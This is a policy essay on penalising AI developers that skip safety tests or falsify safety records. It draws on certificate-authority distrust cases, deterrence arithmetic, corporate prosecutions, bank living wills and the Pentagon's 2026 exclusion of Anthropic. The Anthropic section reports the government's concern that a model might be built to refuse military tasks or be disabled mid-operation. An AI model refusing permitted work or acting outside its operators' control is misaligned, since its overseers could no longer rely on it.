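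A common fund would work less well for AI because so few companies would pay into it. If five developers contributed equally, each would still provide a fifth of the evaluators' income. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five leading developers, a government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster than a new private industry could.

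**Loss of a privileged status.** *Beyond Distrust* argues that a CA that handles EV incidents badly should lose the right to issue EV certificates until it improves. The penalty fits because it removes the privilege the CA misused. Excluding a developer from public contracts would fit less well, since a developer that skips a test for biological risks may still supply a tax office with good software. Officials could also exclude a developer for reasons unrelated to a safety shortfall, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic. Withdrawing any lighter supervision that a developer receives because of its good record would fit better.

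Lamb also proposed an official "at risk" label, under which a CA would have to warn its customers that Mozilla might distrust it. Markham replied that damage to a reputation is harder to measure and control than a technical restriction, so the penalty might be disproportionate. Another participant, Matt Palmer, asked what Mozilla would do if the CA failed to send the warnings. A regulator could avoid that problem by publishing the label itself. Braithwaite and a colleague interviewed executives after corporate scandals and found that they cared about their firm's reputation even when the scandal had not hurt profits, so the label would probably have some effect.

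### Where stopping new releases falls short

A ban on new certificates was the browser makers' most useful penalty after 2018, because it spared existing customers. AI developers can survive at least a short ban on releasing new models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

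But the parallel fails in several ways. Google could let Entrust's old certificates run out because most of them were sound. If a developer skipped a test on a model that millions of people now use, banning its successor would not fix the problem with the existing model. Unlike a certificate, a model also has no expiry date. A pause in general release does not by itself limit what a company trains or uses internally.

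*Beyond Distrust* proposes shortening the life of a CA's certificates in stages, from 398 days to 180, 90, 30 and finally 10, and lengthening it again once the CA improves. A regulator could likewise let a developer offer a model for 90 days at a time and renew the permission only if the tests and records were in order. Without a renewal, the model would go out of use automatically, whereas today somebody has to decide to stop it.

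The essay's other idea is to restrict the domains for which a CA may issue certificates, for example by barring it from .com. Mozilla had rejected such a limit for WoSign. For AI, limiting what a model may do makes more sense than limiting where it may operate. If the missing safeguards concerned hacking, the developer could turn off the model's ability to run code on other computers and leave its other abilities available. The regulator would have to check that the restriction worked, since people regularly find ways around such blocks.

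A mild penalty should burden bystanders clearly less than exclusion would. Palmer applied this test to a plan that would have forced every customer of a suspect CA to obtain a new certificate containing SCTs. He argued that if they all had to get new certificates anyway, Mozilla might as well remove the CA and let them go elsewhere. A rule that made every business customer rebuild its software around a restricted model would fail the same test.

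**Operation by an outside party** is harder to arrange for a model than for certificates. Google could choose from many CAs able to issue certificates for Symantec. Few organisations can run a leading AI model, most of them are the developer's rivals, and each extra copy of the model gives thieves another target. It would be safer to leave the model on the developer's computers and give an outside body control over releases and safeguards. That body should be answerable for its own mistakes, as the CAs that took over from Symantec would have been.

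**Full exclusion** works only if the developer controls every copy. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can save and run them. A government could order websites to stop offering the file and ban the company's later releases, but existing copies would keep working. Browser makers never faced this problem, because a certificate is useless in a browser that rejects it. Downloadable models have to be checked before release, because a later penalty can only deter the next offence.

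Exclusion should also come with conditions for readmission. Ayres and Braithwaite favour a short, painful penalty followed by a longer period in which the offender can earn its place back, because a firm that can shorten its punishment has a reason to cooperate. WoSign's conditions gave it that reason, though it never met them all. A firm with nothing left to lose may stop answering questions, and a regulator would still need answers from an excluded AI developer.

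### Matching the step to the shortfall

The table separates what a regulator should do about the model from what it should do about the developer, because some shortfalls endanger nobody and others need action within hours.

| Shortfall | The model | The developer, first time | The developer, if it happens again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late log entry | No action if the test itself was on time | Public post-mortem | Fuller logging and an approved audit |
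| A skipped test | Run the test now and limit the untested abilities meanwhile | A fine larger than the gain, and an approved audit | No new releases |
| A danger threshold passed without safeguards | Restrict or withdraw it at once, including inside the company | No new releases until an auditor confirms the safeguards | Outside control of releases |
| A backdated or false record | An outside evaluator repeats the tests | Outside control of releases and of the log entries | Full exclusion with conditions for return |

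eMudhra's case supports the separation. Browsers blocked its weak intermediates without first deciding whether the company had been careless or dishonest, and Google settled the company's future later. An AI regulator that had to prove misconduct before it could restrict a dangerous model would act much too late.

A certificate that was logged late can look at first like one that was backdated. In the 2016 discussion, Rob Stradling of the CA Comodo suggested that browsers reject certificates from CAs with a history of backdating unless the log's timestamp was close to the notBefore date. Sleevi pointed out that a gap between the two dates may be innocent. For example, if browsers stop trusting a log, a CA may have to submit an old certificate to a new log long after issuing it. Stradling then narrowed his proposal to log timestamps (SCTs) embedded in the certificate, which the CA must obtain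 before it signs the certificate.

A safety log could use the same idea by dating each notice of a planned test, so that nobody could invent a test afterwards. A developer that filed a result without an earlier notice would have to explain why, and the regulator would treat the entry as late unless other evidence showed it was false.

The row on safeguards is the hardest to apply. A log can show that a model reached a threshold and that the developer released it anyway, but people may disagree about whether the safeguards were adequate, or even about whether the framework required them, as in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project. A ban on new releases is a heavy penalty for an honest disagreement over wording, so unless the danger is immediate, the regulator should first publish its interpretation and give the developer a short time to comply.

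### Should concealment weigh more than error?

The certificate authority (CA) cases suggest that a developer's honesty about a shortfall should affect its penalty. Mozilla punished WoSign partly for its deception, while no browser maker distrusted Let's Encrypt, which had reported its own bug immediately. The two cases also differ in other respects, including the size of the CAs, so they don't prove that honesty explains the different outcomes.

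Becker's theory supplies a better argument. Suppose a developer has skipped a test and must decide what to put in the log. If it admits the fact, it pays a penalty A for certain. If it invents a result, it pays a penalty B, but only with probability q, the chance that somebody finds out. A developer that thinks only of money will lie unless

q × B > A, or B > A ÷ q

If a lie has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, honesty is cheaper only when the penalty for lying is more than five times the penalty for admitting the shortfall. In the earlier example, the penalty for an admitted shortfall would have to be at least $129 million to remove the gain from it, so the penalty for lying would have to be about $647 million or more.

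A false record also makes the milder steps useless. A post-mortem or a fuller log helps only if the regulator can believe what the developer writes, and even an approved auditor has to start from the company's files. The table moves straight to outside control after a proven lie because the regulator then needs measures that do not depend on the developer's word.

The case against weighing concealment so heavily is serious. Victims suffer the same harm whether the developer lied or made a mistake, and an honest company with weak safeguards may be more dangerous than one that falsified a trivial date. Browser makers have also acted severely without proof of deceit, including against Entrust and eMudhra. A regulator can meet most of this objection by deciding separately about the model and the developer, because it can then withdraw an honest company's dangerous model.

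Intent is also hard to prove. Even against WoSign, timestamps proved backdating in only a few cases. An AI developer accused of inventing a result could blame a software fault or a departed employee. If the heavy penalty required proof of intent, regulators might seldom impose it, and q in the formula would be very small.

A more worrying effect is that a company may choose not to find out whether it has fallen short. If the law punishes only false statements, a manager can avoid punishment by running fewer tests and keeping fewer notes. Investigators can't use the logs that OpenAI failed to preserve, whatever the reason for the loss. Regulators could treat a missing record as a skipped test, much as Sleevi treated CrossCert's missing files as a breach in themselves. Carelessness would then carry the same penalty as an admitted shortfall, with a heavier penalty only for a proven falsehood.

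Leniency for honesty must also end at some point, as it did for Entrust. Admitting a failure should reduce the penalty the first time, and reduce it less each time the same failure recurs.

Anthropic has argued that the law should make it a separate offence for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own framework. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that one version of its proposals also gave companies 30 days to correct a violation before any penalty took effect. A grace period suits a late document, but if it also covered skipped tests, the firm in the example could release its model, run the 14-day test afterwards and keep the whole $129 million.

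### Would penalties teach developers to record less?

A developer that expects every entry to become evidence may run fewer tests, describe the results vaguely or discuss them only in conversation. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who act like tough law enforcers get little information, while friendly ones often receive tip-offs from a firm's own staff. They add that staff would have less reason to talk to a regulator that never punished anyone. A regulator therefore has to be approachable at first and willing to penalise later.

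Certificate Transparency is stricter because browsers refuse certificates that lack signed timestamps from public logs. A certificate authority cannot sell a working certificate without creating a public record of it, so it gains nothing by logging less.

An equivalent for AI might work like this:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the finished model and files a notice of each required test before running it.
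2. It files the results, and the log returns a signed receipt that contains the fingerprint.
3. Cloud providers, app stores and public buyers refuse any model that lacks valid receipts for all the required tests.

A developer that left out a test would then have a model it could not easily sell. But each of these parties is a weaker gatekeeper than a browser. A developer with its own data centres would be checking itself unless the law made it an offence to offer an unlogged model. Developers also update their models often, and even a tiny change produces a new fingerprint. Somebody would have to decide which updates need new tests, and developers would press for a lenient rule.

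The logging requirement would have to cover all leading developers. Lamb worried that if Mozilla demanded SCTs only from CAs with a bad record, careless customers would move to CAs that did not have to log. AI buyers might also switch developers if logging delayed only one company's releases.

The default when a record is missing also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to evaluate each leading model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. A browser, by contrast, rejects a certificate that lacks SCTs. Under this stricter rule, an understaffed evaluator could hold up safe models for months. But a log's computer can issue an SCT immediately, and a receipt for a log entry could be equally quick. So it would be reasonable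 to refuse a model that lacks receipts, even if the government's evaluation had a deadline.

Receipts could not guarantee that the entries were true, and they would not help get incidents reported. A buyer can refuse an untested model, but incidents have no such approval step, so a developer that doesn't report one can still sell its product.

To learn about incidents, a regulator would depend on people who can see what the company's records leave out, including employees, customers and independent evaluators working inside the company. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that regulation needs third parties in any case, because a regulator that deals only with the industry will eventually serve it. Each additional person who might report a hidden incident makes discovery more likely, which gives the developer more reason to report it first.

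## Would a leading AI developer be too big to exclude?

A leading AI developer would probably not be too big to exclude if its customers had several months to switch and at least one strong rival was following the rules. A threat of sudden exclusion would be much less credible, and a developer that expects to be spared has little reason to fear the penalty.

A threat fails to deter if carrying it out would hurt the enforcer more than giving way. Suppose a regulator has promised to exclude any developer that falsifies its safety records, and a leading developer then does so. Let E be the harm that exclusion would do to the regulator and the public it answers to. Let T be the harm from tolerating the offence, including the encouragement it gives to other developers. The regulator has a reason to carry out the threat only if

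E < T

The developer can make the same comparison in advance. If it thinks E is larger, it will expect a fine or a warning, even if the law allows a harsher penalty.

The threat does not have to be certain, however. Take the hypothetical firm that earns $17 billion a quarter and can gain $129 million by skipping a test. A 90-day ban on sales would cost it about $16.6 billion in revenue. If the chance of detection is 0.5, and c is the chance that the regulator then imposes the ban, the ban deters if

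0.5 × c × $16.6 billion > G

where G is the gain from the offence. For the skipped test, c has to be only about 1.6 per cent. But suppose the firm could gain $5 billion by releasing a model with an important new ability well before its rivals. Then c would have to be more than 60 per cent. A doubtful threat may therefore be enough against minor cheating and still fail when the stakes are highest. Even the first result assumes that managers take small risks seriously, which Entrust's managers apparently did not.

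### How good the substitutes are

Browser makers could remove Symantec because its customers could buy an equivalent product elsewhere and had time to install it. The leading AI models are nearly equivalent. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a customer who went back to the model that held it would lose about four months of progress.

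Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six.

Models with similar average scores can differ widely on particular tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41 per cent of them and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra on about 21 per cent. A business that depends on the hardest of these tasks might have no good substitute for some months.

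Many companies already use more than one supplier. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology chiefs in 2025, 37 per cent used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. But it also found that companies became more reluctant to switch once they had built agents, because they had tuned their instructions and safeguards to one model. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in the same year that only 11 per cent of the businesses it asked had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Both surveys are old for this market, but they suggest that most large customers could survive losing one developer, though they would have to do a lot of testing first.

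Customers have practice switching models at short notice because developers regularly retire old ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' warning before retiring a model. The replacement usually comes from the same company and works in much the same way, so a forced move to a rival would take longer, but customers could adapt the procedure they already use.

Rivals' limited computing capacity is a more serious obstacle to exclusion than the quality of the substitutes. A CA can issue millions of extra certificates with little new equipment, while an AI developer needs chips for every question it answers. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that expensive short-term computing contracts were the main reason for its operating loss, so spare capacity was evidently scarce. Rivals could not take on all of a leading developer's customers within a week. Over some months they could rent the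 chips it no longer used, though they would have to adapt their software to some of them.

### Who would act together, and who could take over

A few browser makers could force Symantec's customers to replace their certificates. Nobody has comparable power over the customers of an AI developer. The European Commission comes closest, but it controls only the EU market, and an American ban would damage an American company far more than an EU ban would.

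A successor operator is fairly easy to imagine because outsiders already run some of the leading models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic supplies models for classified American systems. Anthropic hands over the finished model to the Defense Department or a contractor, and cloud providers and the department test it. Anthropic then cannot change the model, shut it down or see what users ask.

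The same arrangement could keep hospitals or government offices running for a while after a developer's exclusion, if the model itself was safe. It would not last long, because only the developer's staff know how to improve the model. In a related case, a federal appeals court observed that the Defense Department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". An outside operator would give customers time to move, as the Managed CAs were meant to do for Symantec's customers.

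### What the developers owe

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, though Anthropic expects to grow. Excluding it would put those payments in doubt, and other companies have borrowed and built because they expect to be paid.

In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. A regulator considering exclusion would therefore hear from banks and finance ministries as well as from customers.

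The financial danger of excluding a developer depends on whether the owners of its data centres could find new tenants. If computing capacity is still scarce, rivals will probably want most of the developer's chips, and the owners will find new tenants. If demand is already falling, they may fail to, and exclusion could set off a wider panic. Scarcity therefore protects the lenders, though it also makes it hard for customers to move quickly. The threat of exclusion would be weakest in a slump, when developers may also be most tempted to save money on safety.

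### The argument over a backstop for OpenAI

Investors have already wondered whether the US government would let a leading developer fail. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps government would help finance its data centres. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would have made borrowing cheaper by shifting part of the risk to taxpayers.

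After an outcry, Friar wrote the same evening that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her wording had confused the point. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the United States had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion.

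Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for US chip factories, which he regarded as a different matter. In October the company had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres. OpenAI was therefore seeking public support for its industry, but not a promise to rescue the company itself.

Sacks's argument also holds for exclusion, because it rests on the number of substitutes. But nobody needed a rescue when he promised not to pay for one, and governments said similar things about banks before 2008. The promise would be more credible if somebody had already worked out how to close a developer without hurting everyone who depended on it.

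### Would exclusion hand the lead to China?

An American president who believed the country was in a race with China would hesitate to exclude one of its best AI developers. The fear of losing that race is a strong argument against halting all American developers for long, since the best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind. It is a weaker argument against excluding one of them. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly equal models, the country would keep most of its lead if it lost one of them, and many of the excluded company's researchers would probably move to its American rivals.

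The loss from excluding a company would be greater if it were far ahead of the rest. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so such a gap could open quickly. A regulator that wants to use the threat of exclusion should not assume that today's close competition will last.

Fear of China also rules out some substitutes. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and warned that removing them later would take years. For sensitive work, an excluded developer's customers would have to choose between a few closed American models and a downloadable American model about six months behind.

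### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic, a leading AI developer, from part of its market because of a dispute over how its model could be used, not because of a missed test or a broken safety framework. American intelligence and defence agencies had used the model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use.

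Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The second threat implied that the government needed the company it was threatening to ban as a danger, which made the ban less credible.

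Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies that relied on them, like the Defense Department, had six months to stop. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for civilian work. In early March the department formally applied the label and ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

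Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, gave most of the official reasons in a four-page memorandum. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable the model during a military operation. One of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which Anthropic suggested was a misunderstanding. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

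Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had used two laws.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply chain act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
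| Main reason | The government punished the company for public criticism | The company might design Claude to refuse military tasks |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that only its conduct mattered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

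On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

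### What the users did

Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that contracts had ended, partnerships had frozen and companies had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but in late March the California judge suspended the measures that were before her.

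The military took longer. On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report, confirmed in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including in Maven, a system for analysing intelligence. The whole move took about seven months, compared with the 21 months Chrome took to remove Symantec.

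Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Belfiore (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Maven's supplier, Palantir, said the change had not disrupted operations. Both men had an interest in saying the change had gone well. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less satisfied. The official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government's platform, which does not let users build agents, so the complaint is weak evidence about the rival models.

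Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. His department could replace Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to supply the department. If the government had excluded all four developers for the same reason, it would have had to reverse its decision or do without their models.

The government's own behaviour showed how hard a complete exclusion would have been. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency and NASA began to use it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Officials were much less prepared to give up a product that only Anthropic could supply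 than one that others could also supply. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) also described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

Anthropic lost a prestigious customer but kept its market, and its revenue was about 47 per cent higher in the third quarter than in the second. The case is therefore good evidence that a large and cautious customer can replace a leading model in months, but not of what would happen if every customer had to do so at once.

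Judges did not treat Anthropic as too important to exclude either. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company. The broadest measure, the ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, failed in California because no statute allowed it. To exclude a developer over safety, a regulator would need a law written for that purpose, evidence of the shortfall and a hearing beforehand. It would also have to overcome the suspicion, reasonable after the Anthropic case, that the government was retaliating for political reasons.

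### Arthur Andersen and the prosecutors who came after

Prosecutors have faced the same dilemma with large companies. In March 2002 the US Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, because its staff had destroyed documents about the failed energy company Enron. Clients began to leave at once. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but the firm had already collapsed.

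Like Symantec's customers, Andersen's clients were able to switch, and more than 2,000 public companies among them found other auditors within months. But only four large audit firms remained. In 2005 prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters, but they accepted $456 million and a promise to reform, partly because they feared leaving only three. An AI regulator would have the same problem, because excluding one of five leading developers would make the other four harder to exclude.

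Agreements like KPMG's became common after Andersen's collapse. The company admits the facts, pays and promises to change, and prosecutors drop the charges if it complies. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, collected 255 of them from 2001 to 2012 for his book *Too Big to Jail*. Only about a quarter required an outside monitor, and prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases. He argues that judges should supervise the agreements more closely and that prosecutors should pursue the people responsible.

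The fear behind the agreements may have been exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff, another legal scholar, looked at the publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. But the study covers only convicted companies, and prosecutors may have spared the most fragile ones. Auditors are unusually vulnerable because they sell little except their reputation, and because American rules bar convicted firms from auditing public companies. Most AI customers are buying a capable model and might stay with a convicted developer as long as it was legal.

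Garrett's advice about individuals applies well to AI. If an executive who falsified a safety record were barred from running any AI company, the developer's models would stay available and its lenders would be unharmed. Because the ban would do little harm to others, the threat of it would be credible. But it would not make a dangerous model safe, and a company might shift the blame to a junior employee.

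### Planning a bank's funeral

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how each could fail without a public rescue. The aim was to lower E in advance. Regulators can reject a plan that is not credible, restrict the bank's business until it improves the plan, and eventually order it to sell parts of itself. In 2016 they rejected five plans. Wells Fargo failed to correct its plan in time, so regulators barred it from setting up new foreign banks or buying non-bank companies until the plan was fixed.

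The plans have not yet passed the hardest test. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but they feared that using it would set off an international crisis, so they arranged a state-supported takeover by UBS, which made UBS even larger. In the same month, US regulators guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the legal insurance limit, but let its shareholders lose their money. The Silicon Valley Bank case is more encouraging for AI, because it shows that a government can protect a company's customers without protecting its owners.

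### How exclusion could become believable

A continuity plan for an AI developer would deal with its customers first, since they would suffer soonest. Such a plan might contain:

- a list of customers whose failure would endanger lives or public services;
- for each of them, a substitute model from another developer and the date of the last successful trial;
- computing contracts that pass to a successor if the developer loses its permission to operate;
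- enough money in a separate account to run safe models for, say, six months;
- the names of the staff who would stay to maintain security and monitoring.

Trials of switching matter more than documents. If a hospital group ran its software on a rival's model for one day each quarter, a regulator would know how much a switch would break, and the developer would know that the regulator had this information. The Pentagon had no such trials and found out what would break during its move.

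Contracts can make it easier for customers to leave. They should let customers cancel without penalty if a regulator restricts the developer, and take their data, instructions and test results with them. The EU's Data Act already obliges cloud companies to help customers switch and, from January 2027, bans switching charges, though how far it covers AI models is unsettled. The developer's suppliers, by contrast, should not be free to cancel immediately. Large banks have agreed to wait a short period before cancelling certain contracts when one of them enters resolution, so that the authorities have time to act. Cloud providers could likewise agree to keep an excluded developer's safe models running until its customers had moved.

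Portable contracts make it easy for customers to leave, even over a false rumour, and a developer that fears losing many customers at once may hide its problems. Making the right to cancel depend on a regulator's published decision would reduce these risks.

Limiting the penalty to new models is the least disruptive way to make it believable. The Federal Reserve did something similar in 2018, when it forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond its existing size after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Customers kept their accounts, and the Fed maintained the limit for more than seven years, though it could hardly have kept the bank closed for even a week.

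Such a limit would hurt an AI developer sooner than a certificate authority. If a leading developer could release no new models, and downloadable models kept improving at their recent pace, the downloadable models would catch up with the developer's in about three months. Customers would then choose to leave, each when it suited them, and rivals would have time to get the chips needed to serve them. The developer would lose a great deal, with little harm to the public. This works only if the developer's existing models are safe to leave in use.

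None of these measures would help if all the leading developers had the same shortfall. Symantec's customers could move to CAs that were keeping the rules. If competition had led every major AI developer to skip the same test, customers would have no compliant developer to move to, and nobody would believe a threat to exclude them all. The regulator would do better to make them all pause new releases for the same short period, until each had run the test. None would then fall behind another, although developers abroad could use the time to catch up.
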